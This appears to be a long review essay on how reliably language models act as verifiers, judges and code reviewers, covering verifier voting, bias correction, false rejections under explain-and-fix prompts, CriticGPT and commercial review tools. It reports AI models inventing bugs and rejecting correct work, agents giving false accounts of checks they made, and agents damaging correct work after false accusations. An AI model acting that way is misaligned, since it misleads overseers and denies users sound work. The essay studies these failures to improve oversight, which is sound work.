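Jain and colleagues first tried pooling the verdicts. Under a simple majority, a comment counts as valid if at least eight of the 14 verifiers accept it. The largest error in estimated quality across the six labelled generators was 14.8 points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single verifier. Much of this error came from missing verdicts, which make it harder for a valid comment to reach eight votes. The verifiers failed to return a usable label 9.7% of the time. After the researchers repaired what they could, 3.5% of the verdicts were still missing and the largest error fell to 4.8 points. But the majority vote still rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

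When most verifiers accept nearly everything, a rejection is more informative than an acceptance. The researchers therefore tried a minority veto, which marks a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 verifiers reject it. Its largest error was 2.8 points on the repaired data and 4.4 on the raw data. Missing verdicts affect the veto less because they don't count as rejections. The researchers used human labels to choose the threshold of four, so the veto also needs a labelled set.

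Those errors concern a generator's average quality, and the verdicts on individual comments were much less reliable. The veto accepted 95.5% of the valid comments and rejected 30.9% of the invalid ones, a d' of 1.2, which is hardly more than that of a single verifier at the bounds. In a batch of 1,000, it would pass about 52 invalid comments and reject about 42 valid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel out in the score of 93.5%. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project's web page, suggests treating a vetoed comment as suspect. A person who reviewed all of the roughly 65 vetoed comments in the batch would find 23 of the 75 invalid ones.

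The verifiers also tended to miss the same invalid comments. Even after the data repair, all 14 accepted about 26% of them. If each verifier had independently rejected 20% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have accepted only about 4%. Rejecting a comment whenever at least one verifier rejects it would therefore still miss about a quarter of the invalid ones. It could also reject up to 42% of the valid ones, since all 14 correctly accepted only 58%.

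In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) calculates how such overlap affects answers that must pass several checks in a row. Later checks will also miss most of the errors that survive the first ones, so each further check helps less. In one example, half of the answers are wrong, each check catches 70% of the errors, and the verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are still wrong, about 20 times the share with independent checks. Han recommends verifiers that come from a different model family than the generator, or that use tools or other evidence. The 14 models came from five developers, but this was evidently not enough variety to prevent the overlap.

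### Estimating all the rates at once

The third method applies the correction formula to all verifier-generator pairs at once. Fourteen verifiers and 14 generators give 196 acceptance shares. The 42 unknowns are the quality of each generator and the two rates of each verifier. A regression fits these unknowns to the 196 shares, with a penalty for departing from the human labels where these exist.

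Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because many sets of values fit the shares equally well. The verdicts would look the same if all the generators were worse than they seem and all the verifiers correspondingly more lenient, so comparing verifiers can't reveal a leniency they all share. Labels for one generator reduced the error to about that of the veto, and labels for five reduced it to 1.2 points.

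That last figure is an average over six runs, each of which predicted the one generator left out. The veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six errors, so comparing the two figures overstates the regression's advantage. The generators were also similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each generator is as good as the average of the other five, without using any verifier, would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error but requires labelling about 5,000 comments.

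### When the generator changes

Both the correction and the regression assume that a verifier's rates are the same for every generator, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. The small errors in their estimates suggest that it held fairly well for their six generators, which date from 2023 and 2024. But they want to help developers decide whether to switch to a new model, and new models are usually stronger than those whose outputs people have already labelled.

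Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers on problems with known answers. Acceptance of right answers rose slightly as the generators got stronger, but rejection of wrong answers fell steeply. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, and only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. (Some of the drop may be due to similarity between the two Qwen models, since verifiers tend to accept more from models like themselves.)

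A change of this size can make the corrected score less accurate than the raw one. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from both generators, and the strong generator is right 80% of the time. The verifier then accepts 92.6% of the strong generator's solutions. If the developer corrects this score with the 68% measured on the weak generator, the estimate rises to 96.2%, even further from the true 80%.

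Error rates also depend on how hard the problems are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites false rejection rates of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. It also notes that almost all published rates come from fixed sets of outputs, while a model in training keeps changing. A verifier that worked at the start may therefore miss more errors later, although nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

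A judge can treat even generators of similar strength differently. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large judged the reasoning of two small models on biology questions. It accepted 98.8% of the correct reasoning from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 74.6% of that from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw verdicts. After a correction using the rates measured on Qwen, it appeared 33 points less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

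The same paper gets better results from prediction-powered inference, in which people label a sample of the new generator's own answers. The estimate is the average of those labels plus a fraction of the difference between the verifier's acceptance rate on all the answers and its rate on the labelled ones. The fraction is smaller when the verifier is less informative, so a bad verifier does little harm. In the biology case, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

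Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference goes wrong if the share of right answers in the labelled sample differs from the share in the rest, a difference that doesn't affect the Rogan–Gladen formula. The choice between the two methods depends on whether the share of right answers or the verifier's error rates are likely to change. I expect both to change with a new generator, which favours labelling a random sample of its own answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a compromise that assumes only upper or lower limits on the judge's error rates. None of these methods helps much when the verifier is very weak. At Jain and colleagues' bounds, prediction-powered inference would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 6%.

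### Newer models

Models from 2026 can still agree with people on nearly everything and miss most of the errors. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna check 348 sentence pairs from BLiMP, an English grammar benchmark. Each pair has one sentence meant to be acceptable and one meant to be unacceptable, and about 20 people had rated each pair. For 19 of the pairs, at most half of the raters chose the intended sentence.

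When the models picked the better sentence in each pair, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Yet they found only 9% to 20% of the 19 bad pairs, while a single person found 47%. The models shared the preferences of the benchmark's creators rather than deferring to them, since they weren't shown which sentence was the intended one. When they were shown the intended answer and asked whether native speakers would agree, they found 28% to 40% of the bad pairs, but a smaller proportion of the pairs they flagged were bad.

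The models' false rejections inflated scores as well. Tang and Qu also had each model rate the sentences separately, in English and in Quebec French. Ten smaller language models scored 18.9 points lower on the good pairs that Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Removing everything Gemini flagged raised the ten models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random did. Filtering a benchmark this way removes many of the questions that models get wrong and people get right.

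In a small but extreme case from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge assessed whether 105 responses from recent OpenAI and Anthropic models described something faithfully. It called every response faithful, so it matched the researchers' labels on 102 of them but missed all three inaccuracies. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that raw agreement overstated their ability to tell good answers from bad by tens of percentage points.

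Models don't always accept this much. In the test by Zhu described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught about 90% of the missing points, but it had a checklist of specific claims to look for. The models checking programming feedback had to work out what was wrong with the student's code before they could tell whether a comment was valid.

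## Rejecting correct code: what happens when reviewers must explain and repair

Models that check whole programs tend to err toward rejecting them, the opposite of the bias shown by the models that checked comments on student programs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs met a written requirement. On average, the models rejected 42% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 61% when they also had to explain each rejection and repair the program.

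The programs came from three public benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming problems, and QuixBugs contains small algorithms with known bugs. Each of the more than 700 tasks had a correct program and a faulty one. The models saw one program at a time and could not run it. Jin and Chen used three prompts:

- **Verdict only:** answer yes or no.
- **Explanation:** answer yes or no, then explain briefly why the program does or doesn't meet the requirement.
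- **Explanation and fix:** answer yes or no. If the answer is no, explain the problem and write a corrected program.

Each cell below shows the false rejection rate followed by the false acceptance rate, both averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Verdict only | Explanation | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% / 6% | 59% / 2% | 74% / 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28% / 14% | 27% / 14% | 35% / 10% |
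| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% / 5% | 43% / 4% | 49% / 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% / 16% | 89% / 4% | 83% / 13% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 46% / 17% | 37% / 21% | 62% / 12% |
| Mean | 42% / 12% | 51% / 9% | 61% / 8% |

Asking models for an explanation and a fix raised the share of correct programs that every model rejected on every benchmark, by 4 to 52 percentage points. The largest increase was GPT-4o's on MBPP, from 36% to 88%. Asking for only an explanation had mixed effects, and Gemini and Mistral rejected fewer correct programs than when asked for only a verdict.

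False acceptance fell, but by much less than false rejection rose. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted four fewer faulty programs with the longest prompt and rejected 77 more correct ones. In a calculation from the mean rates, the threshold moved from −0.5 to −0.8, meaning that the models rejected programs more readily with the longest prompt. Their ability to tell faulty programs from correct ones, measured by d', fell from 1.4 to 1.1.

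### A replication with newer models

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, after auditing the benchmarks. The 533 MBPP tasks covered only 91 distinct requirements. The released code defined tests for MBPP but never ran them, and 25 supposedly correct programs from HumanEval and MBPP failed stronger tests.

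| False rejection rate | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, further corrections | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same programs and scoring, so bad labels can't explain the difference between them. The newer models are probably the main reason, although Farrag also changed the sampling settings and the system prompt. The last two rows also include Java programs. In every row, the longest prompt produced about one and a half times as many false rejections as the verdict-only prompt. With a strong model, this adds only a small number of false rejections.

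Some of the extra rejections were correct. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed the first audit, and correcting for these reduced the increase from 5.4 points to 2.2. The figures in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched hardest for defects in programs that the models had rejected. More capable models were less affected by the prompt. On the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5's false rejection rate rose by 1.9 points, compared with 7.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

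### Why asking for more leads to more rejections

Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48%, the model claimed the algorithm was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In another 14% it relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, in 13% it claimed a boundary error (such as "<" where "≤" was needed), and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of these objections may have been valid, given the faulty labels. One of Farrag's checks found 39 new defective programs, and a model had already named the defect in 29 of them.

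Invented requirements also appear in other studies. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), some judges rejected correct functions for reasons unrelated to what the functions did, or because they couldn't see code that the functions relied on. But Jin and Chen's counts combine both prompts that asked for an explanation, so they don't show whether models invented requirements more often when they also had to write a fix.

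Another possible explanation is that a request to explain and fix faults suggests that there are faults. The longest prompt doesn't claim that the program is wrong, but two of its three steps apply only if it is. This explanation fits the results for Gemini and Mistral, which rejected fewer correct programs when asked why the program did or didn't meet the requirement, and more when asked only about faults. But GPT-4o and Llama rejected far more with the neutral request too.

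There is stronger evidence that models give in to outright accusations. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), researchers falsely blamed coding agents for later failures after the agents' work had been verified as correct. Across 14 models, the agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs. But telling a model that its work is faulty is much more leading than asking it to fix any faults it finds.

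The order of the verdict and the explanation also matters. All three of Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so any explanation came too late to change it. GPT-4o contradicted its verdict in 61 answers, and in 93% of these it rejected a program and then defended it in the explanation.

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested the effect of order directly. Twelve models judged 228 modules written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, half of them correct. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but false rejection ranged from 2% to 59%. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then a reason. For three models that gave short answers, Mahmud separately varied the order and an instruction to trace the logic step by step:

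- Moving the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average.
- Adding the tracing instruction but keeping the verdict first lowered it by 1 point.
- Doing both raised it by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false rejections.

In 15 responses to the standard prompt, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. When it gave the reason first, it got all 15 right. Doing so made little difference for models that already reasoned at length. Taking the majority of five answers didn't help, because the models gave the same verdict all five times on more than 90% of the modules.

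Jin and Chen's longest prompt did worse than the verdict-only prompt even though both put the verdict first, so order alone can't explain the difference. A model reads the whole prompt before it writes its first word, so a request for a fix can affect the verdict even when the verdict comes first. The most plausible explanation is that the request made the models more likely to reject code, and the order kept them from correcting that bias by reasoning before they answered.

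### Using the proposed fix as evidence

Jin and Chen's remedy is to run the fix that the model proposes. Their filter works only on rejections that come with a fix:

1. GPT-4o generates extra test inputs that the requirement allows.
2. A script runs the original program and the fixed one on the benchmark's tests and on the extra inputs.
3. If both pass and always give the same output, the fix was unnecessary and the filter accepts the original.
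4. If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix broke a working program, so the filter again accepts the original.
5. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
6. If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's own tests. The model may judge again up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a QuixBugs function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It pointed out that with 35 and 21, the function ends up repeatedly calling itself with the same numbers. Its fixed version returned 7 and passed the tests, so under these rules the rejection would stand.

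In Jin and Chen's experiment, the filter reduced average false rejection from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. No model's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 points on any benchmark. The filter had less effect on the newer models that Farrag tested, where it reversed 62 of 195 false rejections and reduced the rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. Many of the remaining rejections were probably right, because in 64 cases the original and the fix gave different outputs on an input that the requirement allowed, and in 57 of those the fix's output was the one that met the requirement.

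The filter needs some tests to run, but not many. With the MBPP tests switched off, as in the released code, it overturned 19 correct rejections of faulty programs, compared with 11 when the tests ran. When Farrag gave it only the examples printed in the requirement, the false rejection rate was still 8.6%. The filter is therefore most useful when there are a few examples but no thorough test suite, since a thorough suite would expose most faulty programs on its own. New code may have neither, because a project's existing tests don't necessarily cover what a change adds.

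Whether to ask for a fix depends on how the review will be used. Farrag estimates that for every 100 programs, ten of them faulty, the longest prompt adds about two false rejections and supplies about nine working fixes. A developer may find that worthwhile, but an automated pipeline that uses only the verdict gets just the extra false rejections. The fixes also need testing, because 29% of those for programs in which Farrag had found no defect failed the tests or didn't run.

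### Critics that invent bugs

OpenAI ran into the same problem when it trained CriticGPT to help people find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and then rate critiques of the code. They trained one model to predict the ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the first model scored highly.

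CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the models invented bugs or raised trivial points much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT.

The trade-off arises partly because a longer list of complaints is more likely to contain both the real bug and a spurious one. McAleese and colleagues made the critic adjustable by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and picking the one with the highest total of predicted rating and a bonus for each problem it raised. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more invented problems. They didn't know which setting would be best for training other models on the resulting judgments.

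Changing the bonus is like moving a verifier's threshold. CriticGPT caught more bugs and made fewer spurious claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so its training improved something closer to sensitivity. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting, because they removed many of the problems it had invented.

CriticGPT also raised problems in answers that a contractor had rated flawless. In 24% of these cases, a person who then looked at the answer and the critique agreed that there was a substantial problem. When a second contractor reviewed answers rated flawless without seeing a critique, they found a substantial problem in only 6%. CriticGPT therefore found many errors that people had missed, but about three quarters of its objections to these answers identified no serious problem.

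### False alarms in commercial code review

Companies that sell automated code review now try hard to avoid false alarms. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's reviewer, which was checking more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day by October 2025. They accepted missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. A comment is worth making only if its expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it plus the expected harm if it is wrong.

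They accept over-sensitive automated checks in training, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there. They warn against using one verifier for both jobs.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code. But a reviewer that can run code can still reject correct programs. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, permission to run the HumanEval programs it was reviewing. It accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18% of those labelled correct. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it ran commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that, which can show that the fix works but not that the original was broken.

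Anthropic's Code Review, released in March 2026, uses several agents to look for bugs and then check the findings to remove false positives. Its head of product told TechCrunch that the tool prioritizes logical errors over style, TechInformed reported. OpenAI's security tool, Codex Security, also focuses mainly on reducing false positives, according to Techzine.

The companies' figures don't show how often their tools are wrong. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that its engineers marked less than 1% of findings incorrect. But Anthropic told VentureBeat that this figure counts only comments that an engineer closed without making a fix, so it leaves out false alarms that engineers ignored. At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments. The other 47.3% could include correct comments that weren't worth acting on. Neither company reports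 how often its tool flags correct code, which is the figure needed for comparison with the experiments.

### Why the feedback verifiers erred the other way

The models that checked programming feedback accepted nearly everything, and several differences between the two experiments could account for this.

| | Feedback on student programs | Jin and Chen's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Model-written comments on faulty programs | Reference solutions and faulty versions of them |
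| A rejection means | The comment is wrong | The program is wrong |
| Share that is wrong | 7.6% | 50% |
| Prompt | Presents the comments as a teaching assistant's, with "valid" as the example verdict | Casts the model as a senior engineer who reviews code |
| Typical threshold (c) | About +1.2 | −0.5 (verdict only) to −0.8 (explanation and fix) |

Asking for explanations and fixes can't be the main cause, because Jin and Chen's models already leaned towards rejection when they gave only a verdict. The share of faulty programs can't have affected the verdicts either, since the models saw one program at a time. The role assigned in the prompt may have mattered, but neither study varied it. Authorship may also be a cause. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* suggests that judges are harsher on human-written code because it looks less natural to them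 than model-written code.

A tendency to assume that code is faulty could explain both results. Most comments in the feedback study pointed out a fault in a program, so a verifier with this tendency would accept the comments and also reject correct programs. But the student programs were faulty, so the verifiers erred in accepting the wrong diagnosis or remedy. Asking the same verifiers to check comments on correct programs would test this explanation.

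## Auditors that grow suspicious when shown an account of the work

AI agents often deliver their work with an account of how they did it, which lists the requirements they identified, the sources they compared and the checks they made. Chen and colleagues tested how such accounts affect five models acting as verifiers. The models still caught nearly every error, but three of the five rejected much more correct work when the account was elaborate, even though the work itself was the same. The code reviewers that had to explain and repair also changed their verdicts on unchanged work.

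The models audited restaurant recommendations built from real Yelp reviews. In one of the 19 tasks, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville and requires a low price, good food and good service. The verifier sees four candidates with their price tiers, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation. The correct recommendation is Le Sel, in price tier 2 of 4. The wrong one is Chateau West, in tier 3, and in one of the excerpts a reviewer complains about an "$80 substandard meal for two". Every task paired an option that met all the requirements with an option that failed exactly one of them.

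The recommendation came with either no account of the work or one of three accounts written from templates. The concise account had four steps, and the detailed one had seven, with a separate check of each requirement. The fullest account added a claim to have re-examined one requirement. For Chateau West, the assistant falsely claimed to have rechecked the price evidence and confirmed that the restaurant fitted the budget.

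Chen and colleagues also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. Without names, a verifier could not match any of the seven excerpts to a candidate. Each model judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable verdicts. In the prompt, the researchers asked for an independent review and warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong, without saying how often.

### More rejections of correct work

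At every level, the models caught 99% to 100% of the planted errors, and in 98% of those cases they named the requirement the restaurant failed. The table shows how often three of the models rejected correct recommendations.

| Model | Unnamed excerpts, no account | Unnamed excerpts, fullest account | Named excerpts, no account | Named excerpts, fullest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
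| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The false rejection rates of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose less with unnamed excerpts, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. With only 19 tasks, increases of this size could be due to chance. But the uncertainty intervals are also wide enough to include the average effect across the five models, so the results don't show that the Opus models are unaffected.

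Across all five models, each step up in level multiplied the odds of a false rejection by 1.44. One step would raise the average starting rate of 39% to about 48%. Most of the increase came between the concise and the detailed account, and the extra claim of verification added nothing. Chen and colleagues infer that the claims of checking matter, rather than the length of the account. But the fullest account is only one step longer than the detailed one, so this is weak evidence. An equally long account that claimed no checks would be a better test.

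The earlier conclusion that only the threshold moved depends on very few verdicts. With unnamed excerpts, the pooled c fell from −0.94 without an account to −1.58 with a detailed one, while d' rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The models missed about four of 285 planted errors without an account and none with the detailed one. If they had also missed four with the detailed account, d' would have fallen to about 1.9 and c to about −1.2. The account therefore made the models more likely to reject, but it may also have made them worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

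A developer can't always use a model's stated confidence to screen out false rejections. Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma's averages were 75.6 and 91.3, so a confidence cut-off might work for it.

Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, showing the auditor a detailed account prevents seven missed errors but adds 105 false rejections. The account is worth including only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. If a tenth of the recommendations were wrong, the same rates would raise that threshold to 135.

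### What naming the restaurants fixed

Adding the restaurant's name to each excerpt takes almost no effort, and it lowered the false rejection rates of the three affected models by 21 to 33 points. It did not make them less sensitive to the account of the work. Their false rejection rates were 25 to 40 points higher with the fullest account than with none when the excerpts included names, and 21 to 38 points higher when they didn't.

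Some of the rejections without names were reasonable, since a verifier told to check every claim can't know whether the complaint about the $80 meal refers to Le Sel. The models gave this kind of reason in about 60% of the 592 false rejections without names, and never gave it with names. But adding names reduced the total by only 42%, to 342, because rejections on the grounds that no review positively confirmed a requirement rose from about 60 to about 170. The models' stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to how many rejections a fix will prevent.

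Nearly all the other false rejections cited real negative evidence, and their number hardly changed. A few may be defensible, since good restaurants also get bad reviews.

For models that react strongly to accounts, Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the account before the verifier sees it, or having one model check the account and another check the output.

### When nothing on the page exposes the error

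This experiment always showed the verifier the disproving evidence, so it did not test hidden errors. A false claim to have checked the price can do little harm when the price is on the page, but it could do more when the verifier has no independent way to check.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) studied verifiers that had no evidence to consult. They saw a factual question and an answer, with or without the answering model's reasoning. The table covers 500 questions answered by Qwen3-8B, which got 23% of them right. Each cell gives the rate without the reasoning and then with it.

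| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weak verifier became more lenient, and the two strong ones became stricter. Sonnet's accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, but only because most of the answers were wrong. Its d', calculated from these rates, fell from about 1.9 to 1.6.

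When DeepSeek-V3.1 had written both the answers and the reasoning, all the verifiers, even the strong ones, accepted more wrong answers after reading the reasoning. The fear that a good account will lead a verifier to accept an error is therefore justified when the verifier has little other evidence.

### Does the threshold belong to the model or to the prompt?

Chen and colleagues gave all five models the same prompts. When the models were given no account of the work, their false rejection rates still ranged from 22% to 58%, so models differ even under the same prompt. But the same model can also become stricter or more lenient when the prompt changes.

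Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that three models became more lenient in checking a mathematical solution when their context included a completed exchange in which the model had audited and repaired a different solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this lowered false rejection by 2.8 to 11.5 points across the three models and five wordings of the request. The threshold for rejecting a solution rose in all 15 combinations of model and wording, with no detectable change in d'. Two Gemma models that the researchers had excluded for not responding to framing did not follow the pattern, and false rejection rose slightly in one of them.

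The order of the answer options can greatly affect a model's answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six small open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI. Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Before post-training, OLMo 2 called 89% of short chat messages AI-written with the options in one order and none with the order reversed. Across all the models and texts, reversing the options moved the threshold by 0.78 on average and d' by only 0.16. Laubrock concludes that the threshold is a property of the model and the prompt together.

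Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, using a task closer to verification. Five small models judged whether conclusions followed from premises, under many combinations of wording, answer labels and option order. A model's accuracy depended mostly on how far its threshold for calling a conclusion valid was from the middle of its scores. Its ability to rank valid conclusions above invalid ones changed much less, as long as the answer labels were meaningful words. With arbitrary labels such as A and B, some larger models ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards.

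### Telling a verifier how often errors occur

If the prompt moves the threshold, telling the verifier what share of the work is wrong seems a natural way to set it. *HALLMARK* (2026), which examines models that check citations, estimates that if 2% of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be sound. A verifier told that errors are this rare should require more evidence before flagging anything.

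Bayes' rule gives the size of the right adjustment. Suppose a prompt first states that 20% of the texts are AI-written and then that 80% are. Before reading a text, the odds that it is AI-written rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold increase. The odds after reading it should also rise sixteenfold, whatever the text. On the logarithmic scale that Laubrock uses, this is a shift of ln 16, or 2.77.

Laubrock added these statements to the prompt and measured the change in each model's log-odds. In the table, 1 is the ideal shift.

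| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.18 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.84 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.15 | 2.26 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.51 | 1.32 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.42 | 0.44 |

All six models adjusted too little to the stated rate before post-training, and five adjusted too much afterwards. Changing the stated rate mainly shifted the threshold, by 1.19 on average, while d' changed by 0.14 in no consistent direction. In a third of the comparisons, no threshold shift could be measured because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both stated rates.

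The shift also depended on wording. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 3.84 to 2.03 times the ideal when the sentence gave the share of human texts first.

The table shows how such mistakes would affect a verifier that has a d' of 2 and a threshold of zero and has been told, correctly, that 10% of the claims are wrong. The results are for 1,000 claims and assume that the verifier weighs the evidence correctly and misjudges only the stated rate.

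| Adjustment to the stated rate | Wrong claims caught, of 100 | Right claims rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 143 |
| A quarter of the ideal | 77 | 91 |
| Ideal | 46 | 16 |
| Twice the ideal | 12 | 1 |

A verifier that adjusted twice as much as it should would miss 88 of the 100 errors. Even the ideal adjustment misses more than half of them, because it minimises the verifier's total mistakes. Someone who wants to find errors and is willing to recheck good work may be better off not telling the verifier that errors are rare.

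Stating an expected error rate in the prompt also makes the verdicts unreliable as a measure of the actual error rate. If the verifier over-adjusts, the share of work it rejects will partly reflect the stated rate. A developer who guesses that errors are rare, and says so in the prompt, will then see few rejections and may take them as confirmation.

Laubrock's figures may not apply to the verifiers that companies use. The models were small, and most did no better than chance at the task, which was judging authorship. The post-trained models also gave more extreme probabilities in general, which accounts for part of the over-adjustment. A developer can test for the problem by running the verifier on labelled work with several stated rates.

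Verbal warnings are no more precise than stated rates. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, judges checking whether documents were up to date caught fewer problems when the prompt included an incomplete record. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini and GPT-5.5, but it also returned their false alarms to about the same level as without the record. Direct instructions also work unevenly. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri told their models to be as lenient as possible, false rejection fell by 14 points in Ministral 3 14B and by less than 2 in Qwen3.6 35B, where the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

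### Setting the threshold outside the prompt

A developer with access to a model's answer probabilities can use the expected error rate to set a cut-off on the scores instead of stating it in the prompt. In one of Villuri and colleagues' tests, a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged 1,200 conclusions, half of them invalid, and accepted every one. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger for valid conclusions. Accepting only the half with the largest gaps raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Fitting a cut-off to labelled examples and putting four worked examples in the prompt each did equally well.

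In a batch where 8% of the claims are wrong, the same method would reject the 8% with the smallest gaps. This uses the known rate once and can't over-adjust to it. But it rejects a fixed share of every batch, so it will reject good work in a batch with fewer errors than usual and pass bad work in one with more. A fitted cut-off avoids this problem but has to match the prompt, including any account attached to the work. Under wordings that moved the threshold a long way, the cut-off was only 63% to 75% accurate. The calibration method described earlier, which measures a model's lean on a prompt with no real content, reached just 56% here.

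These methods work only if the model's answer scores are higher for most right claims than for most wrong ones, and a model can contain the relevant information without using it in its answer. Laubrock tested this with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six models before post-training. But two of them, OLMo 2 and Apertus, answered "False" to almost everything. OLMo 2's scores gave a d' of only 0.80. Apertus had a d' of −0.88, so it tended to score false statements as more likely to be true than true statements, and changing the threshold could not have corrected that.

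Fine-tuning on example conversations raised d' to 3.4 in OLMo 2 and to the highest measurable value in Apertus. Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 with about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether news texts were AI-written. This raised its d' on newspaper articles to 2.18, compared with about zero after the same fine-tuning without those judgments. But on chat messages, d' fell from about zero to −0.58, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat in the same way. Labelled examples for training a verifier should therefore come from the kind of work it will check.

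## Checking factual claims against retrieved evidence

A fact-checking system has to find its evidence first, unlike the models that audited restaurant recommendations, which were given theirs. Its verdict can usually be "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Models differ greatly in how often they use the last label, and they use it less once a search has returned documents, even when the documents don't settle the claim.

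### From a text to a verdict

A typical system works in three steps:

1. It splits a text into claims that someone could check one at a time.
2. It searches for evidence on each claim and puts the best passages into a prompt.
3. A verifier reads the claim and the passages and gives a verdict.

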